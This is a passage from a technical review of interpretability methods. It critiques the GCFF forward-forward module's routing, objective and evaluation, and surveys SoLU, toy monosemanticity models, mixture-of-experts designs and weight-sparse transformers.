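GCFF keeps the summed pairs but divides the neurons into groups, one for each coarse class. It uses ten groups for STL-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, and about 300 for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are merged into coarser ones.

Suppose a training image shows a dog standing in water, and a three-layer GCFF module receives its CLIP embedding.

1. The training procedure adds the embedding of a partner to that of the photograph. The label "dog" sends the sum to the dog group in the first layer, and the other groups stay inactive.
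2. The dog group multiplies the sum by its weights and applies a ReLU. The loss depends on the goodness of this group alone. It adjusts the weights to raise the goodness if the pair is positive and to lower it if the pair is negative.
3. The group's activity becomes the input to the second layer, where the dog group has its own goodness and its own loss. The third layer repeats the process. No error from the third layer changes the weights in the first.

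Suppose the first layer's dog group has two neurons, one for water and one for grass. Adding the photograph of a dog in water to itself gives the activations (2, 0), with an average squared activation of 2. Adding it to a photograph of a dog on grass gives (1, 1), with an average of 1. The layer can distinguish the pairs because the average is twice as high when the backgrounds match.

What a group learns depends on where the partner comes from. The next table shows the average squared activation of two possible neurons in the dog group. The "dog" neuron has activation 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. The "water" neuron has activation 1 for images with water, which appears independently in half the images in every class.

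| Summed pair | "Dog" neuron | "Water" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| the same dog photograph twice | 4 | 2 |
| two different dog photographs | 4 | 1.5 |
| a dog photograph and one from another class | 1 | 1.5 |

If the positive pairs are the same dog twice and the negative pairs are two different dogs, the "dog" neuron is useless because it responds equally to both, but the "water" neuron helps. If the contrast is between two different dogs and a dog paired with something else, only the "dog" neuron helps. Both neurons help when the contrast is between the first and last rows.

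GCFF's developers describe the contrast as within-class and claim that a group is never exposed to other classes. This is true only if both images in every negative pair belong to the group's own class. If the second image comes from another class, the group learns directly from it, since it makes up half of the input. But if the claim is true, training doesn't teach a group to stay inactive for other classes. A neuron that learned to detect water behind dogs may respond to water behind ships, which would be useful, or to something in pictures of ships that never occurs with dogs.

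Within-class contrast would also explain one of the main findings the developers report, neurons for properties of the environment that don't depend on the foreground object. If the group's label already fixes the foreground object, the background is one of the main things left to vary.

However, routing has a drawback for such concepts. Water appears with dogs, birds and ships, so three groups may each learn a "water" neuron. Each could be monosemantic, but the concept would have three neurons instead of one.

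### Concepts that no single direction expresses

The developers' main argument for GCFF over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that its neurons are non-linear functions of the representation. Its stack of non-linear layers can therefore have a single unit for a concept with a curved layout, which an SAE lacks.

Suppose an embedding stores temperature t along a line, and we want a neuron for mild weather, at around t = 5. A neuron that computes ReLU(wt + b) can't do this, because its activation is always highest at one end of the scale. A neuron in the next layer can combine three such neurons:

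ReLU(t − 4) − 2 ReLU(t − 5) + ReLU(t − 6)

This is 1 at t = 5, falls to 0 at t = 4 and t = 6, and stays at 0 outside that range.

The argument applies only to the deeper layers. A first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of the embedding and applies a ReLU, so its response depends on a single direction, much like that of an SAE's encoder unit. If the important concepts are non-linear, the second and third layers should detect concepts that the first layer and an SAE both miss. One could test this by choosing a concept with a known curved layout and comparing how well the best neuron in each layer detects it.

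The extra flexibility also makes the neurons harder to interpret as features of CLIP. A non-linear module can compute "water or grass, but not both" from an embedding that stores water and grass separately, even if CLIP never uses that combination. A monosemantic neuron might therefore represent a concept that the module constructed. Forward-forward training also doesn't require the module to reconstruct the embedding, so no reconstruction error measures how much of CLIP's information the neurons leave out.

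### The evaluation on CLIP embeddings

The developers evaluated 430 selected neurons and report two alignment scores, 0.829 and 0.824, and a kappa of 0.687. Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If two raters judged each case as a match or not and accepted 82.9 and 82.4 per cent of cases, they would agree on 71 per cent by chance. A kappa of 0.687 would then mean that they agreed on about 91 per cent. This is good agreement and suggests that the judgements were not arbitrary.

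The selection of neurons is a more serious problem. The developers pre-screened them by CLIP similarity, so the scores describe only neurons that had already passed a related test. Suppose 100 of a layer's 1,000 neurons would score 0.95 and the rest would score 0.3. If a perfect screen selected those 100, their average would be 0.95, while a random sample would average about 0.37. Liu and Han avoided this problem in their study of ICA by drawing components at random.

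CLIP also produces the embeddings that the neurons receive. If CLIP places two kinds of image close together for a reason people would not recognise, a neuron may respond to both and still pass a CLIP-based screen. An independent image model would be a better screen, but using no screen would be better still.

The total of 430 neurons is hard to reconcile with the stated procedure, which selects 20 neurons per layer. Three layers would give 60, and no number of layers would give 430, which is not a multiple of 20. Selecting 20 neurons per layer from each of the ten STL-10 groups would give 600. Some other step must have added or removed neurons, and without knowing what it was, a reader can't tell what share of the module's neurons the scores represent.

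The scores used only the 20 images that most activated each neuron, so a neuron like the one in the earlier example, which responds strongly to one concept and weakly to others, would still pass as monosemantic. All 430 neurons could be monosemantic, or many could be polysemantic with one dominant concept.

The evaluation also lacks comparisons that would show how much GCFF contributes. The most important would apply the same screening and scoring to CLIP's own neurons and to an SAE trained on the same embeddings. If the SAE also scored 0.82, GCFF would be an alternative to it. It would also be useful to test an untrained module of the same shape, because CLIP already places images with similar content close together, and even a random combination of its coordinates may have top images with something in common. If that module scored 0.82, GCFF's training would have had no measurable benefit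 on this test.

The developers also claim that the concepts become more abstract with depth, although nothing in training specifies a level of abstraction. This would be interesting because other researchers impose such an order deliberately. For example, *HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) uses a coarse-to-fine strategy to guide a forward-forward network from low-level cues to high-level meaning.

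But the input to GCFF's first layer is an embedding from a trained vision-language model, which already contains abstract concepts, so the rise can't be the usual progression from edges to objects. It could come from the extra non-linearity of the deeper layers, or from the screen, if the screen selects different kinds of neuron at different depths. Raters who didn't know which layer a neuron came from could provide a fairer test, especially if they also rated neurons from an untrained module.

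### Rotated and duplicated neurons

Goodness alone cannot align concepts with neurons, because it is the squared length |z|² of the activation vector z, and rotating z doesn't change its length. Without a ReLU, rotating a group's neurons therefore changes neither the goodness of any pair nor the loss.

In the earlier example, a dog in water has the code (1, 0) and a dog on grass has (0, 1). After a 45-degree rotation these become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The table shows the average squared activation for each summed pair.

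| Summed pair | Original | Rotated, no ReLU | Rotated, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water twice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| grass twice | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| water and grass | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the ReLU, the rotated neurons' outputs no longer distinguish "grass twice" from a negative pair, so the loss is lower for the original axes. Non-negative contrastive learning works by the same mechanism.

How much the ReLU helps depends on the data. If the values before the ReLU are symmetric around zero (z and −z are equally likely), the ReLU halves each neuron's average squared activity, so the average goodness is ½E|z|² under every rotation. In the Gaussian model of Giannitrapani and Frezza, where all directions are equivalent, rotation changes neither the distribution of goodness nor the loss. The ReLU can therefore select axes only if the data have asymmetry or other structure that distinguishes them. GCFF has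 no identifiability theorem for its neurons, whereas non-negative contrastive learning has one for inputs that fall into classes.

The objective also doesn't prevent neurons from duplicating each other. Suppose one neuron has activation a and another is never active. If both instead responded to the same inputs with activation a/√2, their squared activations would still add up to a²/2 + a²/2 = a², so the goodness of every pair and the loss would stay the same.

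The thresholds do encourage some variety. A group with two "water" neurons and none for grass has low goodness when it receives the same dog on grass twice, so the loss pushes some neuron to respond to grass. But once every kind of image activates enough neurons, nothing pushes duplicate neurons to learn different features.

Some forward-forward networks use peer normalisation, which prevents individual neurons from being extremely active or inactive, according to *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025). GCFF does not include this term. Adding it would help keep neurons in use, but would not prevent two moderately active neurons from being identical.

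Measurements on other forward-forward networks suggest the concern is realistic. Giannitrapani and Frezza trained convolutional networks to distinguish clean photographs from distorted ones, and measured how evenly the variance before the ReLU was spread over different directions. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, the layers scored between 0.02 and 0.09. For layers with 32 or 64 channels, this is equivalent to one to four equally strong directions. These layers therefore had far more neurons than independent signals. This doesn't prove duplication, because neurons can be strongly correlated without being copies.

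Duplicates would also affect how we interpret the evaluation. If ten neurons respond to snow, each counts as a separate success, so 430 well-aligned neurons could represent far fewer than 430 concepts.

Giannitrapani and Frezza found that networks trained on the difference G₊ − G₋ without fixed thresholds can take another shortcut by increasing their weights. Doubling all of a layer's weights quadruples every goodness value, which widens any existing gap without separating the inputs any better. In ten epochs, goodness for positive inputs grew by a median factor of 133 in the fastest-growing layer on one dataset. Fixed thresholds kept this growth below a factor of two.

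Their own remedy replaces |z|² with zᵀΣ₋⁻¹z, where Σ₋ is the covariance of the activations for negative inputs. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points in eight of nine combinations of dataset and depth. But this goodness is unchanged by any invertible linear map of z, including stretches and skews, so it has even less influence on which axes the neurons follow. A better forward-forward objective can therefore make a representation more useful without making single neurons easier to interpret.

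### Whether GCFF avoids sparsity

GCFF has no penalty on activity and no limit on the number of active neurons within a group, so the developers' claim is correct in that narrow sense. But routing imposes structural sparsity. On STL-10, one group in ten is active for a training image, so about 90 per cent of the neurons are inactive if the groups are equally large. On ImageNet, about one group in 300 is active, or 0.33 per cent of the neurons, which is half the share of active features in Qin and colleagues' large non-negative CLIP model. The ReLU can also deactivate neurons within the active group.

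Unlike in an SAE, the label rather than the activation determines which units may be active. The group structure therefore contains information that an SAE has to learn. The label supplies up to 3.3 bits per image with ten classes and up to 8.2 with 300. GCFF receives no labels for concepts such as water or snow, so its discovery of those concepts would still be unsupervised. But the labels determine which images each neuron learns from, so they may account for part of its selectivity.

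An image without a label also can't be assigned to a group by class, so interpreting new images requires running all the groups or choosing one in some other way. If all the groups run, the sparsity exists only during training, and neurons receive images from classes that their group may never have been trained on.

Forward-forward training also tends to produce sparse activity without any routing. *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tosato et al., 2025) found that neurons can organise into category-specific ensembles, with each category activating only a few neurons. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that earlier studies consistently found sparse activity and strong specialisation. The groups in GCFF therefore use wiring to impose a pattern that tends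 to emerge anyway.

Tosato and colleagues also tested whether layer-by-layer learning was responsible for the sparse ensembles. Networks trained by backpropagation on an ordinary objective didn't typically develop them, but networks trained by backpropagation on the forward-forward objective could. This suggests that the objective matters more than the absence of a backward pass. The result also weakens the biological argument for GCFF, because selective neurons may not require a local learning rule.

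This sparsity could arise from summing pairs. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU is 1 for water and 0 for grass. It contributes 4 to the goodness of "water twice" and 1 to that of the negative pair "water and grass". If its value for grass falls to −1, it still contributes 4 to "water twice" but 0 to the negative pair. Training can therefore lower the goodness of negative pairs by driving neurons below zero for images that don't strongly activate them, and the ReLU then sets those values to zero.

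Yang (2023), in *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm*, analysed the standard version, with separate positive and negative inputs. He measured the sparsity of an activation vector h with n neurons by

S(h) = (√n − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the activations and ‖h‖₂ is the vector's length. The score is 0 when all neurons are equally active and 1 when only one is active. For one input, a training step raises the activity that it shares with similar positive inputs and lowers the activity that it shares with similar negative ones. If an input has the activations (1, 1) and a similar negative input activates only the first neuron, the step might change them to (0.8, 1), which is slightly sparser.

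Yang derived a condition for when a training step increases the sparsity of an input's activations. In tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, usually more than half of both the positive and the negative inputs satisfied it. The theory doesn't explain why so many did. It also assumes an extremely wide layer and steps too small to switch any neuron on or off. It therefore describes how activity becomes more uneven, but not how neurons become silent.

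Neither the routing nor the emergent zeros show that sparsity makes GCFF's neurons monosemantic. One could test this by keeping the same number of groups but assigning images to them at random, which would preserve the structural sparsity but remove the label information. Training with a single group would remove both. If the alignment scores remained high with a single group, the case for GCFF as an alternative to a sparsity constraint would be much stronger.

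There is already some evidence that forward-forward networks don't need explicit sparsity to classify accurately. Giannitrapani and Frezza compared their objective with the strongest published alternative, a goodness function that counts only the largest activations. The accuracies of the two were statistically indistinguishable on two of three datasets. But this experiment measured how well a classifier could use the whole layer, not whether single neurons had clear meanings.

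### Classification accuracy

GCFF can also train an image classifier from scratch, and its developers claim the best results of any forward-forward algorithm. Their comparison gives SCFF much lower scores on photographs than Chen and colleagues reported for it:

| Method and source of the figures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's original, in the GCFF comparison | 94.0% | 60.6% | – |
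| SCFF, in the GCFF comparison | 98.2% | 74.9% | 66.7% |
| SCFF, as Chen and colleagues report it | 98.7% | 80.8% | 77.3% |
| GCFF | 98.4% | 75.8% | 68.4% |

GCFF beats SCFF only in its developers' own comparison. It is 5 points behind the SCFF figures from Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and almost 9 points behind on STL-10. Differences in architecture could explain this, and comparing the two algorithms in the same smaller network would be legitimate. The amount of training data may also matter on STL-10, where most images have no labels. SCFF can learn from these images, but GCFF can't route them to a group.

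In its developers' own comparison, GCFF beats SCFF by only 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on STL-10, although GCFF uses class labels to train its features and SCFF doesn't. Supervised methods would be a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues list two supervised forward-forward variants at 78.1 and 84.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with GCFF's 75.8. In May 2026, two months before GCFF, Yao and colleagues also claimed new best results for forward-forward methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The GCFF study doesn't compare GCFF with any of these methods.

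## Activation functions, layer width and expert routing

Researchers can also change the network itself to make its neurons monosemantic. They have tried activation functions that make neurons compete, wider layers, routing among many small experts, and removing most of the connections between neurons. Nearly all of these designs bring sparsity back in some form. The main exception is a set of toy models whose neurons became monosemantic with no sparsity penalty and no increase in loss, although this worked only when each input contained few features.

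### Neurons that suppress each other

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of language models, which process each token separately. If x is the vector of inputs to the layer's neurons, a softmax linear unit (SoLU) gives neuron i the activation

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is neuron i's share of the layer's total, so the shares add up to 1. A neuron with a large input takes most of the total and pushes the other neurons' outputs towards zero. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature that lies along one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three-quarters of it.

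The next table shows how much of each vector's length remains after SoLU is applied to the earlier codes for water and grass, with each concept at strength 4.

| The image shows | Original code | Length kept | Rotated code | Length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water only | (4, 0) | 98% | (2.83, 2.83) | 50% |
| grass only | (0, 4) | 98% | (−2.83, 2.83) | 70% |
| both | (4, 4) | 50% | (0, 5.66) | 100% |

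Like an L1 penalty, SoLU favours the monosemantic axes only if the two concepts don't occur together too often.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding LayerNorm after the activation function removed this performance loss. LayerNorm subtracts the average activation in a layer and rescales the result to a standard size. With it, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and training was less than 1 per cent slower.

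The rescaling also undoes part of what SoLU does. SoLU turns a feature spread across two neurons, (2, 2, 0, 0), into (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0), which has a length of 1.25, compared with 3.8 for the feature that lies along one neuron. After LayerNorm both have a length of 2, so the next layer receives the spread-out feature at full strength. LayerNorm preserves only the effect of competition between neurons within a single input. Two neurons with inputs of 4 and 1 differ by a factor of 4 before SoLU and by a factor of 80 after it, and LayerNorm doesn't change how dominant the first one is.

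Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features in the first tier line up with neurons and dominate whenever present. Those in the second tier spread over many neurons at low activations, and LayerNorm amplifies them when nothing stronger is active. To check this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded.

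They also read the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models improved once they could superpose features again. But they had originally added LayerNorm to help with optimisation, which may also have contributed to the recovery.

### What the human ratings measured

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers rated 60 random neurons from each of ten models, five with SoLU and five without. They didn't know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron they looked at about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly, and had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations.

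In "Softmax Linear Units", evaluators looked for a simple rule describing when each neuron fires. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons and 35 per cent of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model the figures were 42 and 33 per cent, a difference of about five of the 60 neurons tested per model, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so competition between neurons accounts for only part of the gain.

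The ratings used the same kind of evidence as the GCFF evaluation. Elhage and colleagues later became pessimistic about this evidence because a neuron's strongest activations turned out to be a poor guide to its weaker ones, particularly in models designed to have clean strong activations. SoLU models are designed this way, and the ratings covered activations before LayerNorm, where weaker activations are hardest to see.

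The networks did contain neurons that had been hard to find before. Separate neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. In larger models, some neurons split. For instance, neurons for particular hexadecimal characters replaced a single neuron for hexadecimal text. Feature splitting can therefore occur in a network's own neurons, so it isn't always a by-product of training an SAE.

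SoLU has no sparsity penalty and rarely sets an activation to exactly zero. But it multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax weight, and because the weights across a layer add up to 1, few neurons can keep a large part of their input at the same time. This works like a soft sparsity constraint inside the activation function.

### Equal loss, different neurons

The poor performance of SoLU without LayerNorm suggests that monosemantic neurons are costly. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found cases where they cost nothing. Their data had 512 features, each present with probability 1/64 and a strength between 0 and 1, so an input contained about eight features. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers. A network with one hidden ReLU layer received these numbers and learned one of three tasks:

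- The feature decoder restores the original 512 values.
- The re-projector predicts a different random compression of the same features.
- The absolute value calculator receives the compressed difference between two sets of features and returns the size of the difference for each feature.

Because the true features are known, Jermyn and colleagues could measure monosemanticity by switching on one feature at a time and dividing each neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999.

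Feature decoders with 1,024 hidden neurons reached the same loss at every learning rate, but those trained at higher rates had far more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were almost monosemantic. Training can therefore reach very different solutions with the same loss, much like the equally good monosemantic and polysemantic solutions that Tang and colleagues described for SAEs.

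The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias filters out interference from other features. If each feature is a random unit vector in the 64 dimensions, eight other features together add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A bias of −0.4 would stop nearly all of this noise from activating the neuron, but it would also hide the neuron's own feature when that feature is weak.

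Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training by starting every bias near −1, so that no neuron was active. An inactive ReLU layer gets no gradient, so they let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate, and switched this decay off for the second half of training. The decoders became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. Their loss and monosemanticity matched those of the best model trained with an L1 penalty.

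Each of these models, even the most monosemantic, still relied on a small group of polysemantic neurons that responded to most features. There were 65 of these neurons when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32, and about 130 when it had 128. Together they computed a roughly linear function of the input, which adjusted the network's confidence in its output.

The re-projector gave similar results. In the absolute value task, the more monosemantic models had a lower loss, but producing them reliably required a higher learning rate or slower bias decay in addition to a negative starting bias. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, also worked, but the bias had to be chosen more carefully. Jermyn and colleagues tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

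### When extra neurons help

Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, although the proportion peaked at one neuron per feature. Using a negative starting bias to make neurons more monosemantic slightly raised the loss in layers of 256 to 512 neurons, but lowered it in layers of more than 512, which had more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons.

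Extra neurons add computation. To reduce it, Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random before training, but the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computation.

These results depend on each input containing few features compared with the 64 input dimensions. A rough rule from compressed sensing is that exact recovery requires at least on the order of s × ln(1/ε) dimensions, where s is the average number of features present and ε is the probability that a given feature is present. The table also shows how strong the interference is for a neuron that detects a single feature with an average strength of 0.5.

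| Chance that a feature is present | Features per input | s × ln(1/ε) | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 8 | 33 | 0.20 |
| 1/32 | 16 | 55 | 0.29 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 133 | 0.58 |

At 1/8 the interference is as strong as a typical feature, so no bias can separate the two. Consistent with this, monosemanticity in the experiments peaked at about 1/32 and had almost disappeared at 128 features per input. It also fell when features were extremely rare, because the negative biases decayed before the network had learned the features. A slower decay helped.

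The method uses no sparsity penalty or routing, but it relies on sparsity in the data and starts with every neuron in the layer inactive. Sparsity emerges in the trained neurons, since a neuron that responds to a single feature is inactive for about 98 per cent of inputs.

Jermyn and colleagues' approach may not work in language models, which probably have more features than neurons. Jermyn and colleagues also used squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy, which favoured polysemantic neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron example.

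### How a router works

GCFF assigns inputs to groups by their class labels, but in a mixture-of-experts network the router learns the assignment. It multiplies the input by a weight matrix to get one score per expert, turns the scores into shares with a softmax, and keeps the k highest. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two have shares of 0.64 and 0.24. The router rescales these to 0.73 and 0.27 so they add to 1. The layer's output is the sum of the two experts' outputs, weighted by the rescaled shares.

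Training can collapse, with the router sending every input to a few experts while the others learn nothing. A standard remedy is to penalize uneven use of the experts. The penalty spreads the inputs over the experts, but doesn't require the inputs sent to one expert to have anything in common.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether routing reduces superposition. They extended the toy model of Elhage and colleagues by giving each expert its own small compression of the feature values. With 100 features, they compared a dense network of 20 dimensions with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. They mainly measured the number of features per dimension, where a value above 1 means superposition. The dense network had the highest value, and the value fell to around 1 as the number of experts rose.

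Part of this trend may come from the formula, which averages over experts and then divides by k:

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Here ‖Wᵉ‖² is roughly the number of features in expert e, and m is the number of dimensions per expert. Chaudhari and colleagues define pₑ as the expert's average weight after rescaling. These weights add up to 1, so dividing by k lowers the result for networks with more active experts, even if their experts are equally crowded. The networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts had k = 1, 2 and 5, respectively. If pₑ is instead the probability that an expert is active, the values add up to k and the formula compares the networks fairly.

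The dense network also reconstructed the features more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In these tests, less superposition came with higher loss.

Chaudhari and colleagues found that most experts were not clean detectors. They trained 100 networks with ten experts each and counted the features that each expert stored without superposition. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored none this way and 387 stored exactly one. When they initialised the router so that each expert started with its own set of features, the number with none fell to 335. Experts mostly kept the important features that the router sent them at the start.

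### Less superposition does not align neurons

An expert with no superposition can still have polysemantic neurons, like those in the rotated code for water and grass. In this toy model, an expert's output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and rotating its hidden layer leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the output stays the same. The router selects which expert handles an input, but nothing in the model aligns concepts with individual neurons inside that expert.

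The exception is an expert with only one dimension, because a one-dimensional space can't be rotated. If the expert stores a single feature, its one neuron is monosemantic, which is a good reason to make experts very small.

Small experts can still represent concepts inefficiently. Chaudhari and colleagues show that a network could avoid superposition completely by having a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. Every neuron could then have a single meaning, but many neurons would represent the same concept. With 100 features and five present at a time, the network would need about 75 million experts, and each feature would appear in nearly 3.8 million of them.

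### Monet, MoE-X and very small experts

Monet, short for "mixture of monosemantic experts for transformers", builds many experts from a small number of parts. In its horizontal version, each expert combines a first layer from one shared pool with a second layer from another. Two pools of 512 layers give 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts from only 1,024 stored layers. A vertical version splits each expert's neurons into two halves. Chaudhari and colleagues describe Monet's purpose as editing what a model can do by controlling which experts are active.

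Because experts share parts, an expert may have a single meaning even when its neurons don't, which limits what "monosemantic" can mean here. In the horizontal version, a neuron in one first-layer part belongs to 512 experts and has the same activation in all of them. If one of these experts handles chemistry and another handles Korean, the neuron is used for both.

Monet's sparsity is built into its architecture. According to *Monet*, an online explainer, this design loses the usual efficiency benefit of mixture-of-experts models. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) warn that having so many experts also makes training more sensitive to uneven routing, which leaves some experts underused.

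MoE-X keeps larger experts but also makes the activity within them sparse. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that wide networks with sparse activity tend to have more interpretable units, but take too much compute to train directly. A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide layer in which every neuron outside the chosen experts is zero. For example, eight experts of 1,000 neurons each are equivalent to a layer of 8,000 neurons, and if only two experts are active, routing alone sets 75 per cent of those neurons to zero. If 90 per cent of the neurons in the active experts are also zero, the total rises to 97.5 per cent.

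Yang and colleagues get this second kind of sparsity by enforcing sparse activation inside the experts and making the router prefer the experts whose activity is sparsest. They report better next-word prediction than GPT-2 and better interpretability than SAE-based approaches. MoE-X is an alternative to training a separate SAE, but it has more kinds of sparsity than an SAE. Because the router selects for sparsity, which isn't the same as relevance, interpretability scores that rise with sparsity would favour this design.

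A 2026 proposal, *Interpretable by Construction*, makes experts as small as possible. Each expert has rank 1, so it reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back, much like a single neuron. A router first chooses among pools of experts and then among the experts in them. In early models, the pools came to specialise in code, biomedical text and academic citations without labels.

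The author calls the project a bet and acknowledges that individual experts are not yet monosemantic and that knowing which inputs activate an expert doesn't reveal what it computes. The project also has not yet shown that an expert's function explains its effect on the output. All the models so far have had fewer than a billion parameters and trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs. The author wants to see the design work with at least 8 billion parameters before trusting it at larger scales.

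A commenter on the proposal pointed out that superposition could move into combinations of experts. For example, one expert alone could mean "dog", another alone could mean "cat", and both together could mean "bird". The model allows up to 12 active experts per token in each layer, so many such combinations are possible. The author suggests checking whether pairs of experts are active together about as often as they would be if they were independent. This test would give false alarms, because perfect detectors for "dog" and "labrador" are also far from independent. A better test would compare the pair's effect on the output with the effect of each expert alone.

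### Experts inside an existing model

The previous designs require a new language model. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, instead replace single MLP layers in models that others have already trained. Their Mixture of Decoders keeps a dense hidden layer z of the original size and lets a sparse set of experts control how it affects the output:

y = Σₙ aₙ(cₙ ∗ Dᵀz)

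All experts share the matrix D, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so only the list of scaling factors, cₙ, is specific to expert n. A TopK rule sets all but a few of the weights aₙ to zero. Sharing D makes very large numbers of experts practical. For GPT-2, a layer with 21,490 experts has 37.7 million parameters, whereas separate decoders for all the experts would need about 51 billion.

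The main comparison is with transcoders, which are wide layers that learn to imitate an MLP layer while keeping few neurons active. A transcoder with K active neurons can combine only K output directions. An expert in the Mixture of Decoders can use as many output directions as D allows, so a few experts can imitate the original layer more closely. In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, Mixture of Decoders layers harmed next-word prediction less than transcoders did at every level of sparsity. Single experts detected concepts such as news topics about as well as transcoder neurons and better than units in TopK SAEs. They were also competitive with transcoders for steering.

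In one respect, these experts are harder to interpret than SAE units, because an SAE unit always adds the same direction, while an expert's contribution depends on the dense hidden layer. With scaling factors of (1.5, 0.1), an expert turns (2, 1) into (3, 0.1) but turns (0.5, 4) into (0.75, 0.4). We can't tell which direction an expert adds just from knowing that it is active, and the neurons in z can be as polysemantic as before.

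Oldfield and colleagues call their approach layer-level sparsity, but TopK is an explicit sparsity constraint on the experts, like the one many SAEs place on units. Fitting the layers took 480 million tokens, far fewer than training a language model takes, although the router adds some computation whenever the model runs. The layers tended to develop one expert that was active for every input and performed a common transformation. They could be trained without this expert but performed slightly worse.

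### Sparse connections

Barez and colleagues take the hidden features in SoLU models as evidence that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight-sparse transformers do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with nearly all weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The connections are thus selected during training, unlike the random wiring that Jermyn and colleagues tried.

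Limiting the number of connections can break the rotation symmetry. Suppose one neuron in the next layer depends on water and another depends on grass. The original code requires two connections, but after a 45-degree rotation each of those neurons must read both inputs, which takes four. These counts don't depend on how common the two concepts are, so the constraint avoids one weakness of an L1 penalty on activations. However, it favours whichever features the next layer uses. If that layer uses only the total amount of water and grass, the rotated code requires fewer connections because one of its neurons already carries the sum.

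To test whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

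The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The components involved have 41 connections in total, so most of those connections do something else. When Gao and colleagues checked the units on ordinary training text, only some were exactly monosemantic.

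Another circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is much stronger evidence for an explanation of a circuit than a plausible description of its neurons.

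Activations are still sparse in these models. Gao and colleagues also required three-quarters of activations to be zero at each point where they defined a unit. As they removed more weights, activity in the residual stream became sparser by itself, as measured by kurtosis. Their results therefore don't show what sparse connections would achieve alone.

Sparse models have much greater drawbacks than SoLU models. Gao and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Wider networks improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but keeping the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. One possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. Each bridge works like an SAE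 whose units are the sparse model's own activations, and its encoder has a TopK limit, which brings back the usual sparsity constraint.

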